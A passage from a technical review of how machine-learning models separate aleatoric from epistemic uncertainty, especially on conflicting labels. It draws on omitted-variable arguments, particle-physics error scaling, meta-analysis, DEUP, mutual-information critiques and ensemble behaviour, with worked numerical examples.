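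In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)$, and all other uncertainty as epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on which inputs are included. If there are no inputs, the uncertainty about the roll of a fair die is purely aleatoric. If $x$ contains the die's starting position and every detail of its motion, mechanics determines the outcome and the variance is zero. They conclude that one can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart only relative to a model and a data set.

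### What a missing variable does to the variance

Let $Z$ be a variable that affects the outcome but is absent from the data. Gruber and colleagues apply the law of total variance at a fixed $x$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,Z]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]\big)^2\big],$$

where both averages run over the values that $Z$ takes at this $x$. The term with the variance inside is the noise that would remain if $Z$ were known. The term with the square is the average squared error from predicting with $x$ alone. Someone whose model lacks $Z$ counts the whole sum as aleatoric. For someone whose model includes $Z$, the squared error is epistemic.

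In the sine-and-cosine data at $x=0$, $Z$ is the choice of curve, and the two terms are 1 and 25. These match the estimates of the ensemble whose members divide between the curves, so its spread would measure the variance due to the missing variable. However, the formula does not imply that training will divide the members this way, since every member fits the same mixture.

The X-ray labels, coded as 0 and 1, have a variance of 0.25. If $Z$ is the radiologist's name, the noise term is 0 and the squared error is 0.25. If a fair coin produced the labels instead, and there is no variable to add, the noise term is 0.25 and the squared error is 0. The recorded pairs are the same in both cases, so arguing that conflict is ignorance requires some knowledge of where the labels came from.

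Leaving out $Z$ can also make aleatoric uncertainty look too small. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain X-ray are ill at one clinic and 50% at another, and each clinic supplies half the data. The pooled rate is 70%, with variance 0.21, of which 0.17 is noise and 0.04 is squared error. The true variance is 0.25 at the clinic with the 50% rate, so the pooled model understates it there, and 0.09 at the other clinic, where the model overstates it. Gruber and colleagues prove that a model without $Z$ can understate the variance for some values of $Z$ but not for all of them.

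Missing inputs are common in image data too. Gruber and colleagues mention colour, which black-and-white photographs lack, and radar or lidar (laser range-finding) readings that would help a self-driving car. They use such cases to argue against the claim that large networks are flexible enough to make model uncertainty negligible. That claim holds only if the inputs include everything relevant and contain no measurement errors, and a network given black-and-white photographs lacks colour information however flexible it is.

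Their treatment of labelling errors goes further against the standard view. Let $T$ be the patient's true condition and $Y$ the recorded label. Then

$$P(Y{=}1\mid x) = P(T{=}1\mid x) + P(Y{=}1,T{=}0\mid x) - P(Y{=}0,T{=}1\mid x).$$

If 90% of patients with a given image are ill and a clerk flips one label in ten at random, 9% of the records will be ill patients labeled healthy and 1% will be healthy patients labeled ill. A network that fits these records perfectly predicts a 0.82 probability of illness, and more records from the same clerk will not move it toward 0.90. Gruber and colleagues class this gap as model uncertainty, which makes it epistemic. Random labeling mistakes are about as close to pure noise as real data gets, but they still leave an epistemic error if the network is meant to predict the disease rather than the recorded label. The gap disappears for images where exactly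 half the patients are ill, because the two kinds of mistake cancel.

### Particle physicists widen the error

Experiments often report different values for the same particle's mass or lifetime. The Particle Data Group compiles these results and publishes a best value for each property, and PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) describes how it combines measurements that disagree. Suppose $N$ experiments report values $x_i$ with errors $\delta x_i$. The group gives each one the weight $w_i = 1/(\delta x_i)^2$ and computes

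$$\bar x = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \delta\bar x = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^{-1/2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_i w_i(\bar x - x_i)^2.$$

If the experiments estimate their errors correctly, $\chi^2$ will be about $N-1$. A larger value means that the results scatter more than their errors allow. The group then usually keeps the average but multiplies its error by a scale factor

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N-1}}.$$

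Two experiments might measure the same quantity as $10\pm1$ and $14\pm1$. Their average is 12, with an error of $1/\sqrt2=0.71$. Each result is two units from the average, so $\chi^2=4+4=8$ and the scale factor is $S=\sqrt8=2.83$. Scaling raises the error to $2.83\times0.71=2.0$, half the distance between the two results. If the experiments were ten times as precise, at $10\pm0.1$ and $14\pm0.1$, the unscaled error would fall to 0.07, but $S$ would rise to 28.3 and the final error would still be 2.0. Greater precision within each experiment therefore does not reduce the uncertainty caused by their disagreement.

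PDG reasons that a large $\chi^2$ probably means at least one experiment underestimated its error. Since nobody knows which one, the group assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. It describes the procedure as an attempt to "address this ignorance by increasing the error", and readers can take a large $S$ as a sign that more measurements are needed. When $\chi^2/(N-1)$ is very large, the group may not use the average at all, and it might well make that choice at a ratio of 8.

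A Gaussian process with a weak prior and a noise variance fixed at 1 would give the unscaled error of 0.71, because its posterior variance does not depend on the targets. Applying the scale factor makes the epistemic estimate depend on how much the targets disagree.

Physicists can justify that step because a particle's mass has one value, so the disagreement cannot come from the mass. They also know how much scatter to expect, since each measurement comes with an error estimate. Image labels usually come without one, and the outcome a network predicts may really be random. Without an independent estimate of the noise, we can't tell whether the scatter is larger than expected. A rule that widened the epistemic estimate at every conflict would also widen it for random outcomes such as coin tosses.

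### More patients or more studies

Medical researchers meet a similar problem when several trials of one treatment give different results. A random-effects meta-analysis combines the trials without assuming that they all measure the same effect. It assumes that the true effect in study $i$ is $\mu+u_i$, where $\mu$ is the average over all studies of this kind and $u_i$ is that study's own deviation, with variance $\tau^2$. The deviation might come from the hospital, the dose or the patients' ages. If each of $k$ studies has $n$ patients, and single patients vary with variance $\sigma^2$ within a study, then the average result has variance

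$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}{k}=\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{kn}.$$

Enrolling more patients in each study shrinks $\sigma^2/(kn)$ toward zero but does not change $\tau^2/k$, the between-study variance divided by the number of studies, so the total variance cannot fall below $\tau^2/k$. The table compares the resulting errors for $\sigma^2=100$ and $\tau^2=4$ with the errors calculated assuming a single shared effect.

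| Studies | Patients in each | Error if all share one effect | Random-effects error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Increasing the number of patients from 500 to 50,000 reduces the random-effects error by only a tenth if there are still five studies, but by nine tenths if the patients are spread over 500 studies.

For the measurements of 10 and 14, the random-effects calculation gives the same answer as the physicists' method. The sample variance of the two results is 8. Their stated errors account for 1, which leaves $\tau^2=7$, and the error of the average is $\sqrt{8/2}=2.0$. The two methods give different answers when the stated errors differ. If the results are $10\pm0.1$ and $14\pm1$, PDG's weights give an average of 10.04, which the scale factor does not change. A random-effects analysis with $\tau^2=7$ weights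 the results by $1/7.01$ and $1/8$, which gives 11.9. Under the random-effects assumptions, a very precise study mainly reduces uncertainty about the effect in that study and provides little information about how far that effect lies from $\mu$.

The usual likelihood for a neural network multiplies the probabilities of all examples as if they were independent draws, which corresponds to the table's shared-effect column. Gruber and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when one person labels many images. Treating those labels as independent is the same error as treating a hundred readings by two radiologists as a hundred independent opinions. A data set with a million examples from five sources may therefore leave more epistemic uncertainty about the average rule than one would expect from its size.

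Random-effects reasoning treats only part of the conflict as ignorance, though. Suppose a doctor wants to know the effect at a new hospital. Even if the average effect $\mu$ were known exactly, the effect at that hospital would still have variance $\tau^2$. Running more studies removes doubt about the average, but the forecast for the next hospital can't have a standard deviation below $\tau$ until someone finds out why the studies differ.

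### Measuring ignorance by avoidable error

PDG and the meta-analysts compare results with one another, while *DEUP* (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction; Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compares a model's predictions with outcomes. Lahlou and colleagues object to ensemble spread because it misses misspecification. If all the networks make the same systematic error, their predictions agree and the spread is small.

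Their definition starts from the expected loss of a predictor $f$ at an input $x$, $R(f,x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,f(x))\mid x]$. The lowest expected loss that any predictor could have at $x$ is $A(x)$, which they use as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. A predictor that achieves it is a Bayes predictor. Epistemic uncertainty is the excess risk, the part of the loss that a better predictor would avoid:

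$$\mathrm{ER}(f,x)=R(f,x)-A(x).$$

For squared error, if the outcome has mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, a prediction $f(x)$ has expected loss $\sigma^2(x)+(f(x)-\mu(x))^2$ and excess risk $(f(x)-\mu(x))^2$. Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network that learns its own variance puts both terms of the expected loss into its aleatoric estimate. Under Lahlou and colleagues' definition, the squared error in the mean is epistemic, whether it comes from too few examples or from a model that cannot represent $\mu$. For log loss, the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones.

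If a network outputs 0.5 for the evenly split X-ray, its expected loss is 0.69. No prediction from the image alone could do better, so the excess risk is 0. If the network outputs 0.99 instead, its expected loss is 2.31 and the excess risk is 1.61. An ensemble whose members all output 0.99 would have no spread, so the standard epistemic estimate would be 0 despite this excess risk.

The definition does not cover uncertainty from missing variables, because the Bayes predictor uses only $x$. In the sine-and-cosine data at $x=0$, a network that predicts 5 has an expected squared error of 26. The Bayes predictor has the same error, so the excess risk is zero. DEUP thus supports the claim that a wrong function class creates epistemic uncertainty, but under its definition, conflict due to an unrecorded source remains aleatoric until the source is added to the inputs.

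To estimate the excess risk, Lahlou and colleagues train a second model, the error predictor. They first fit the main model on its training set. They then run it on examples held back from training, compute the loss on each, and train the error predictor to output that loss. Held-back examples are essential here because losses on the training examples are usually too small. Subtracting an estimate of the noise, $a(x)$, from the predicted loss $e(x)$ gives the epistemic estimate

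$$u(x)=e(x)-a(x).$$

In active learning, data is too scarce to hold out much of it. Lahlou and colleagues therefore test the current model on each newly labelled example before adding that example to the training set. The main model keeps changing as the data grows, so they give the error predictor features that describe the current state of training, such as the density of the training data near $x$ and the variance of an ensemble or a Gaussian process there.

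The noise estimate $a(x)$ must be obtained separately. If the process is known to be noiseless, $a(x)=0$. If researchers can measure the same input repeatedly, as biologists do when they replicate an assay, they can estimate the noise from the variance of the results. If neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)=0$ and use the predicted loss as a conservative estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This is good enough for ranking inputs if the noise is about the same for every input.

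When data conflict, DEUP's result depends on how the repeat labels are collected, even if the network and its training data stay the same. Suppose a hospital has the same X-ray read ten more times by whichever radiologist is free. The readings vary, $a(x)$ comes out near 0.69, and DEUP reports almost no epistemic uncertainty. If one radiologist gives all ten readings, the readings agree, $a(x)$ is about zero, and DEUP counts the whole 0.69 as epistemic.

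In their main experiments, Lahlou and colleagues tested how well the method predicts errors. In one test, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and then ran it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. To teach the error predictor about unfamiliar images, they trained copies of the classifier on eight classes at a time and recorded the errors on the other two. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error on the house numbers, for a smaller network (ResNet-18) and a larger one (ResNet-50). A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the images by predicted uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error. The last column gives the chance that a house number receives higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

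| Method | Correlation with error, ResNet-18 | Correlation with error, ResNet-50 | Detection of house numbers, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.381 | 0.401 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the errors better than the ensemble but was no better at detecting the unfamiliar images. It also depended heavily on the added features, and did worse than the ensemble when its error predictor received only the image.

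In another test, the task was to predict how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, using 1,385 pairs tested on one cell line. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.47 for DEUP, 0.30 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.14 for dropout sampling. Every method produced intervals that were too narrow. Intervals meant to contain 68% of the outcomes contained 36% with DEUP and about 11% with the other two methods.

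Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract a noise estimate in either test. For the images, they ignored inconsistent human labelling because measuring it would have required a separate study with people. For the drugs, they note that replicate experiments could have provided a noise estimate. Both sets of results are therefore for predictions of total error. They are decent evidence that errors on held-back data reveal failures that disagreement among networks does not detect, but they do not show whether subtracting a noise estimate can separate ignorance from noise where labels conflict.

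### How much is left to chance

The omitted-variable argument, taken to its conclusion, leaves very little aleatoric uncertainty. Mechanics determines how a die lands, the date of the next earthquake depends on stresses already in the rock, and even a clerk's typing error presumably has a cause. Outside quantum physics, it is hard to name an outcome that a complete enough description of the world would not determine. If every unrecorded cause counts as ignorance, the coin and the two radiologists are both cases of epistemic uncertainty, and the term no longer helps anyone decide whether to look for more information.

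The best reply is to call uncertainty epistemic only if someone could actually collect the missing input. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen already do this by asking whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues likewise distinguish missing variables that could be measured from those that are impossible to observe with acceptable effort. They add that what will count as aleatoric is not yet settled while people are still designing a data set. By this rule the coin toss stays aleatoric, because nobody is going to film every toss and solve the equations of motion. The radiologists' conflict is epistemic if the hospital kept their names, and so is the conflict at the lane split if the car has a navigation system. Both call for another input variable, since more examples with the same variables would not help.

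Under this rule, whether the conflict is epistemic or aleatoric depends on who is classifying it. The hospital can look up who read each X-ray, but a researcher elsewhere with an anonymised copy of the data cannot. Even if both trained the same network on the same pairs and got the same outputs, the conflict would be epistemic for the hospital and aleatoric for the researcher. No calculation that uses only the network and its training data can therefore give both of them the right answer.

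The missing input must also be available when the model makes its prediction. If the hospital assigns the next X-ray to either radiologist at random, knowing who read the earlier ones does not help the model predict the next reading. Knowing this does show that the two radiologists apply different thresholds, which they could discuss and align.

For the X-ray, it matters whether the even split is treated as noise or ignorance. A hospital that treats it as noise has no reason to investigate further, whereas one that treats it as ignorance would start by looking up who made the readings. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States mentions the opinion that the choice is unimportant if it doesn't affect any conclusion relevant to a decision. The laboratory had a risk model whose structure and inputs are almost entirely deterministic, which made it hard to say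 which uncertain inputs were matters of chance. It set out to check the opinion by categorising the uncertainties in different ways.

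## The view that the reported split tracks neither kind

The standard view and its opponents both assume that there are two kinds of uncertainty, and disagree about which kind conflicting data belongs to. Other researchers doubt that "epistemic" and "aleatoric" name two definite quantities, or that networks' uncertainty estimates measure them. If they are right, the size of the epistemic estimate on conflicting data need not indicate whether the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from noise.

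### Several quantities under two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, list what researchers have meant by the two terms. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness of the process that generates the training data, the randomness of the data used to evaluate the model, and the entropy the prediction would still have after infinitely more data. It has also meant the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is the usual aleatoric estimate.

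These can all differ, for example when one of the two radiologists retires after the X-ray has received a hundred evenly split, unsigned readings. The training labels have an entropy of 0.693 nats. The hospital's new test labels have an entropy of 0, because the remaining radiologist always reads this image the same way. The aleatoric estimate is 0.688, the same as for fifty heads and fifty tails. The entropy after infinitely more data is 0.693 if the new readings come from the old mixture and 0 if they come from the remaining radiologist.

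"Epistemic" has had three meanings in the same literature: the fall in the prediction's entropy that infinitely more data would bring, the entropy of the parameters, and mutual information. Parameter entropy can be high even when every plausible setting gives the same prediction. Mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run fall. For a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, mutual information is 0.193 nats before the first toss. If the coin has two heads, the entropy will eventually fall by 0.693 nats, and if the coin is fair, it will not fall at all. The 0.193 is the average fall over all possible biases, and it may be far from the actual fall for a particular coin.

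### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the two terms with quantities derived from a decision. Someone must choose an action $a$ before learning the value of $z$, and will then suffer a loss $\ell(a,z)$. If $p_n$ is the model's prediction for $z$ after $n$ observations, its uncertainty is the expected loss of the action that looks best under that prediction:

$$h[p_n]=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}[\ell(a,z)].$$

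If the action is to guess a number and the loss is squared error, the best guess is the mean and $h$ is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, the best action is to state $p_n$, and $h$ is the entropy. The choice between variance and entropy therefore depends on what the prediction is used for.

To say how much of this uncertainty is reducible, one must also specify a plan $\pi$ for collecting data:

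$$h[p_n]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,h[p_\infty]}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,h[p_\infty]}_{\text{reducible}}.$$

This works for any method that turns data into predictions, including a single network. For the hospital, $z$ is the remaining radiologist's next reading. With the same network and training data, the reducible part is about 0 if the hospital plans to collect more unsigned readings from the old mixture, and 0.693 if it plans to collect readings from the remaining radiologist.

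Nobody can collect infinite data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the expected reduction in uncertainty from a finite amount. Their proposal makes the question precise, but it is still hard to answer because the future data usually have to be simulated with the model, and the estimate is poor if the model simulates them badly.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give similar advice in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts). They would keep the two terms as loose labels but ask researchers to state which source of uncertainty they want to reduce, or which task the estimate serves. In one of their examples, a chatbot receives a vague question. The uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given the text so far, but a follow-up question might remove it.

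### Two surviving models

Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a case in which reasonable definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. A learner has ruled out every model except two, one that gives the outcome a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among the plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it is the number of plausible models, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain out of infinitely many. Some methods instead measure how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of the input, which cannot be determined from the two remaining models alone.

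*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) includes the same case and proposes axioms for measures of uncertainty, where $Q$ is a second-order distribution over class probabilities. No measure should be negative. Epistemic uncertainty should be zero when $Q$ puts all its weight on one probability, and largest when $Q$ is uniform. It should grow, or at least not shrink, when weight in $Q$ moves outward around an unchanged mean, and stay the same when $Q$ shifts without changing shape. Aleatoric uncertainty should not fall when $Q$ shifts toward even odds.

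Mutual information lacks some of these properties. It is 0.193 nats for a uniform $Q$ and 0.693 for the two surviving models, so complete ignorance does not give the highest value. It also changes when $Q$ shifts. It is 0.027 for a $Q$ spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.030 for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. (The paper reports a wider gap, 0.04 against 0.08 bits.) Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

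Their axioms have a problem too. If we start from a uniform $Q$ and move each probability $p$ to 1 with chance $p$ and to 0 otherwise, the mean stays at one half, all the weight moves outward, and we end up with the two surviving models. Under the strict version of the outward-movement axiom, epistemic uncertainty must rise, which contradicts the axiom that a uniform $Q$ already has the maximum. Under the weaker version, it must not fall, so the two surviving models tie with the uniform $Q$. The axioms therefore do not imply the near-zero score that Kirchhof and colleagues derive from them.

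Mutual information rises when weight moves outward around a fixed mean, although Wimmer and colleagues also list this among the properties it violates. Entropy is concave, so moving weight this way lowers the average entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged. Their other two objections are correct, but whether they matter depends on whether one wants to measure disagreement or how little the learner has ruled out.

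### Why a high aleatoric estimate forces a low epistemic one

With $K$ classes, the entropy of the average prediction cannot exceed $\ln K$. Since mutual information is this entropy minus the aleatoric estimate,

$$I(y;\theta)\;\le\;\ln K-\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m].$$

With two classes, an aleatoric estimate of 0.6 limits the epistemic estimate to at most 0.093, and an aleatoric estimate of 0.693 limits it to zero. Regression has no such limit, because variance has no upper bound.

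The bound is harmless if the members output even odds because they have learned that the odds are even. But members can also output even odds because they have barely been trained, or because a penalty pulls their outputs toward the uniform distribution. The epistemic estimate is then zero even though the network has learned almost nothing. Evenly split labels also push the members toward even odds, and therefore the epistemic estimate toward zero, whatever caused the split.

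Wimmer and colleagues also consider the start of learning, when ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a fair coin. They infer that the difference can at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

In their experiments the aleatoric estimate started high instead. They trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10. Wimmer and colleagues report these averages over the test images in their supplement, scaled so that the maximum total is 1:

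| Share of training data | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| 2% | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| 5% | 0.253 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 50% | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| 100% | 0.048 | 0.071 |

The photographs were equally noisy throughout, yet the aleatoric estimate fell by 93%, so most of the initial estimate reflected a lack of training rather than noise. The epistemic estimate rose when the training data increased from 1% to 2% of the full set, although it should have fallen. This fits the broader finding, cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, that the two estimates tend to rise and fall together.

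The reported split also depended on the estimation method. When Wimmer and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to 5% of their resolution, the ensemble gave 0.762 aleatoric and 0.006 epistemic uncertainty. A Laplace approximation, which trains one network and samples others from a Gaussian around its parameters, gave 0.380 and 0.474 on the same digits. On shrunken CIFAR-10 photographs, the Laplace approximation, rather than the ensemble, gave almost no epistemic uncertainty.

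### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) presents a problem in which the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual definition. The input $x$ is either 0 or 1. A fair coin first sets a hidden bit $J$ to 0 or 1. All training examples have $x=0$, and their labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to $J$. The task is to predict the label $Y_\star$ at $x=1$, which equals $J$.

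The training data $D_n$ is independent of $J$ however large $n$ becomes, so

$$I(J;Y_\star\mid D_n)=I(J;Y_\star)=H(J)=\ln 2 .$$

Knowing $J$ would determine the answer, so the aleatoric term is zero and all 0.693 nats are epistemic by the mutual-information measure. No amount of training data reduces this uncertainty, but observing a single label at $x=1$ eliminates it.

Epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined both as mutual information and as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, because the two definitions give opposite results here. Under the first, all the uncertainty is epistemic. More training data would remove none of it, so under the second it must all be aleatoric, even though the aleatoric term is zero.

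The hospital with one remaining radiologist is a case of this kind. Let $J$ be that radiologist's reading of the borderline image. One signed reading would determine $J$, but a million more unsigned readings would give no information about it, because they split evenly whichever of the two radiologists said "pneumonia".

A defender can answer that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data from the same distribution. Young accepts this but says the definition then has to specify which ways of collecting data it allows, as Bickford Smith and colleagues do with their plan $\pi$. He adds that people use the narrower meaning in practice, whatever definition they give. Active-learning programs respond to high epistemic estimates by sampling more from the same distribution, and researchers test new estimators by checking that the estimates fall as the data set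 grows.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. One is aleatoric and remains for someone who knows $J$. To define the others, let $EU(n)$ be the mutual information after $n$ examples, $EU_\rho$ the lowest value that unlimited further draws from the training distribution could bring it to, and $EU'$ the lowest value that some wider set of collection methods could reach. Then

$$EU(n)=\underbrace{EU(n)-EU_\rho}_{\text{sample-reducible}}+\underbrace{EU_\rho-EU'}_{\text{mechanism-reducible}}+EU',$$

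where $EU'$ is zero in the construction. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is the part that goes away only if the data comes from somewhere else. This gives the second view's strongest cases a place of their own. If a conflict comes from an unrecorded source and the source will be fixed when the model is used, the remaining doubt is mechanism-reducible.

The contradiction is exact only if the training data never includes $x=1$, but it nearly holds when such examples are rare. Suppose the label at $x=1$ matches $J$ only 90% of the time. The mutual information is then $0.693-0.325=0.368$ nats. If one training example in ten thousand has $x=1$, Young's bound implies that at least 0.092 nats remain after 7,800 examples. Ten labels collected deliberately at $x=1$ bring the expected value below 0.0061 nats.

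Young also derives what one further observation $Z$ is worth. The expected fall in epistemic uncertainty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,I(J;Z\mid D_n)-\mathbb{E}\,I(J;Z\mid Y_\star,D_n),$$

the information that $Z$ gives about $J$, less the information it would still give to someone who already knew the answer. If the training distribution says nothing about $J$, the term on the left is zero, so further training data cannot lower the epistemic uncertainty and might raise it. In the two-region problem the change is exactly zero. Young found a rise with Gaussian processes in which $J$ sets the amplitude of the function outside the training range. Between 2 and 32 training points, the mutual information at a point just outside the range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145.

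### Ensemble spread at two extremes

Young then compares the true mutual information with the spread of an ensemble. In one experiment, each training example was a separate small task with a newly drawn $J$. The network received twelve tosses from $x=0$ as input and had to predict the label at $x=1$, which matched $J$ 90% of the time. He trained an ensemble of eight networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The true epistemic uncertainty within each task was 0.368 nats throughout. The ensemble's estimate averaged 0.231 nats after ten training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000.

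The networks were in effect learning from conflicting data. Twelve tosses have only 4,096 possible outcomes, so each input recurred about 1,900 times, with targets split evenly between 0 and 1, and all eight networks moved to an output of 0.5. Networks that represented the possible values of $J$ would have split between outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, and their mutual information would have been the correct 0.368. Young proves that whenever training leads every network in an ensemble to the one prediction with the lowest expected loss, the spread of their predictions goes to zero, whatever the true epistemic uncertainty is.

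As with the radiologists' names, whether that is a failure of the ensemble depends on whether anyone could look up $J$ in time for the prediction. The experiment confirms that well-trained members can agree with each other about conflicting data even when knowing the hidden source would explain most of the conflict.

At the other extreme, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly. Young analyses a linear model with more weights than training examples and labels without noise. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions along which the training inputs lie. In all other directions they keep their random starting values. If those starting values have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new input $x_\star$ is

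$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x_\star$ is the part of $x_\star$ that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. A Bayesian whose prior gives the weights standard deviation $\tau$ would have a variance of $\tau^2\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$. The ensemble is therefore off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Doubling the scale of the starting values quadruples the reported ignorance although the data is unchanged. Ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights and 20 examples matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

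Practical ensembles stop training early and fit their data imperfectly. Young argues that they fall between these extremes. That is plausible, but the proofs do not cover a deep network trained once on a fixed data set, which is the case that matters most for conflicting labels.

### A test for the wrong kind of data

If the training distribution carries no information about $J$, the epistemic term cannot fall as the training set grows. A fall large enough to exceed sampling error would therefore refute that hypothesis. Young's test computes the mutual information for many simulated data sets of a smaller size and many of a larger size, then compares the averages. With two possible values of $J$ and $m$ data sets of each size, it rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level if the average falls by more than

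$$2\ln 2\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}},$$

which is 0.021 nats for $m=8000$. In ten runs on a problem where the data said nothing about $J$, the test never rejected. In ten runs on a problem where the data did identify $J$, it always did, with an average fall of 0.036.

The test can only reject a hypothesis, not confirm it, because a flat curve may mean either that the data is of the wrong kind or that learning is slow. The calculation also requires the exact mutual information, which is available when researchers have written down every candidate explanation beforehand. For an ordinary network, researchers would have to use an estimate such as ensemble spread, which Young has shown to be unreliable. A hospital with only its unsigned readings and a trained network therefore could not run the test.

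### Uncertainty that stays in the weights

Another kind of uncertainty also remains with unlimited data but does not affect the predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so the data can never determine their order.

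If the network has more units than the function needs, two units can also split the contribution of one. Suppose a necessary unit has input weights $w_1$ and output weight $w_2$. It can be replaced by two units, one with $w_1$ and $w_2$ multiplied by $\sqrt c$ and the other with them multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. Their contributions are $c$ and $1-c$ times the original, so the function is unchanged. The sum of squared weights, which training commonly penalises, is also unchanged. All values of $c$ between 0 and 1 therefore fit the data equally well and have the same penalty, so the posterior stays spread over all of them.

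In Rügamer's simulations, the variance of the predictions vanished as the data grew, while the variance of the weights stayed constant. He counts the remaining weight variance as epistemic. It is mostly harmless for predictions, but it matters for procedures that use the weights directly, such as methods that protect important weights while a network learns a new task. Young describes the result as the dual of his own, in which the uncertainty about the answer itself is irreducible. A wide posterior over weights therefore does not indicate uncertainty about how to resolve a conflict in the training data. The exact results are for networks with one hidden layer, and deeper networks have further redundancies that the theory does not describe.

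### Larger networks that disagree less

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested estimates against two expectations. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, and it should rise when the model has more parameters, because more functions then fit the same examples. Both hold in Bayesian linear regression. With $k$ uncorrelated features, $n$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the epistemic variance is

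$$\frac{k}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}.$$

They trained networks with two hidden layers, ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024, on three image data sets. In ensembles of ten, a larger network raised the average mutual information in none of the comparisons on MNIST, 17% of those on SVHN and 15% of those on CIFAR-10. In most cases, larger networks disagreed less with one another. Adding data lowered mutual information in every comparison on MNIST but in only 42% of those on CIFAR-10. With dropout sampling, mutual information also failed to rise with network size in almost every comparison.

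Fellaji and colleagues blame the approximations, not mutual information itself. They prove that, under an exact posterior, expected mutual information cannot rise with more data if outcomes are independent given the parameters. Young's rising curve doesn't contradict this proof, because his Gaussian process doesn't meet the independence condition. Knowing $J$ gives only the amplitude and leaves the function unknown, so the outcomes remain correlated. The proof does apply if the whole function is treated as the unknown instead of $J$.

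The expectation about model size has weaker support, since they can prove it only as an average over smaller models and do not know why the estimates shrink. An ensemble's estimate on conflicting labels may therefore depend on how large its members are, although Wimmer and colleagues found that epistemic estimates hardly changed with network size on a small synthetic data set.

To restore disagreement, Fellaji and colleagues propose a "conflictual loss". The name refers to conflict between the members of an ensemble and has nothing to do with conflicting data. Each member has a favourite class $c$ and minimises

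$$-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big(\ln p(y\mid x,\theta)+\lambda\ln p(c\mid x,\theta)\Big),\qquad \lambda=0.05,$$

as if every twenty real examples came with one invented example of class $c$. Where real data is scarce, these small biases make the members disagree. With this loss, the estimates met both expectations in at least 96% of comparisons.

The loss adds very little disagreement where labels conflict. Suppose a two-class input has evenly split labels, and two members that favour opposite classes reach the lowest loss. They give one of the classes probabilities of $0.55/1.05=0.524$ and $0.476$, and their mutual information is 0.001. If all the labels agree, the members give the labelled class probabilities of 1 and 0.952, and their mutual information is 0.017, about fifteen times higher. More data would not remove the disagreement in either case, because the number of invented examples grows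 in proportion to the number of real ones.

### Whether a wrong number can still rank inputs

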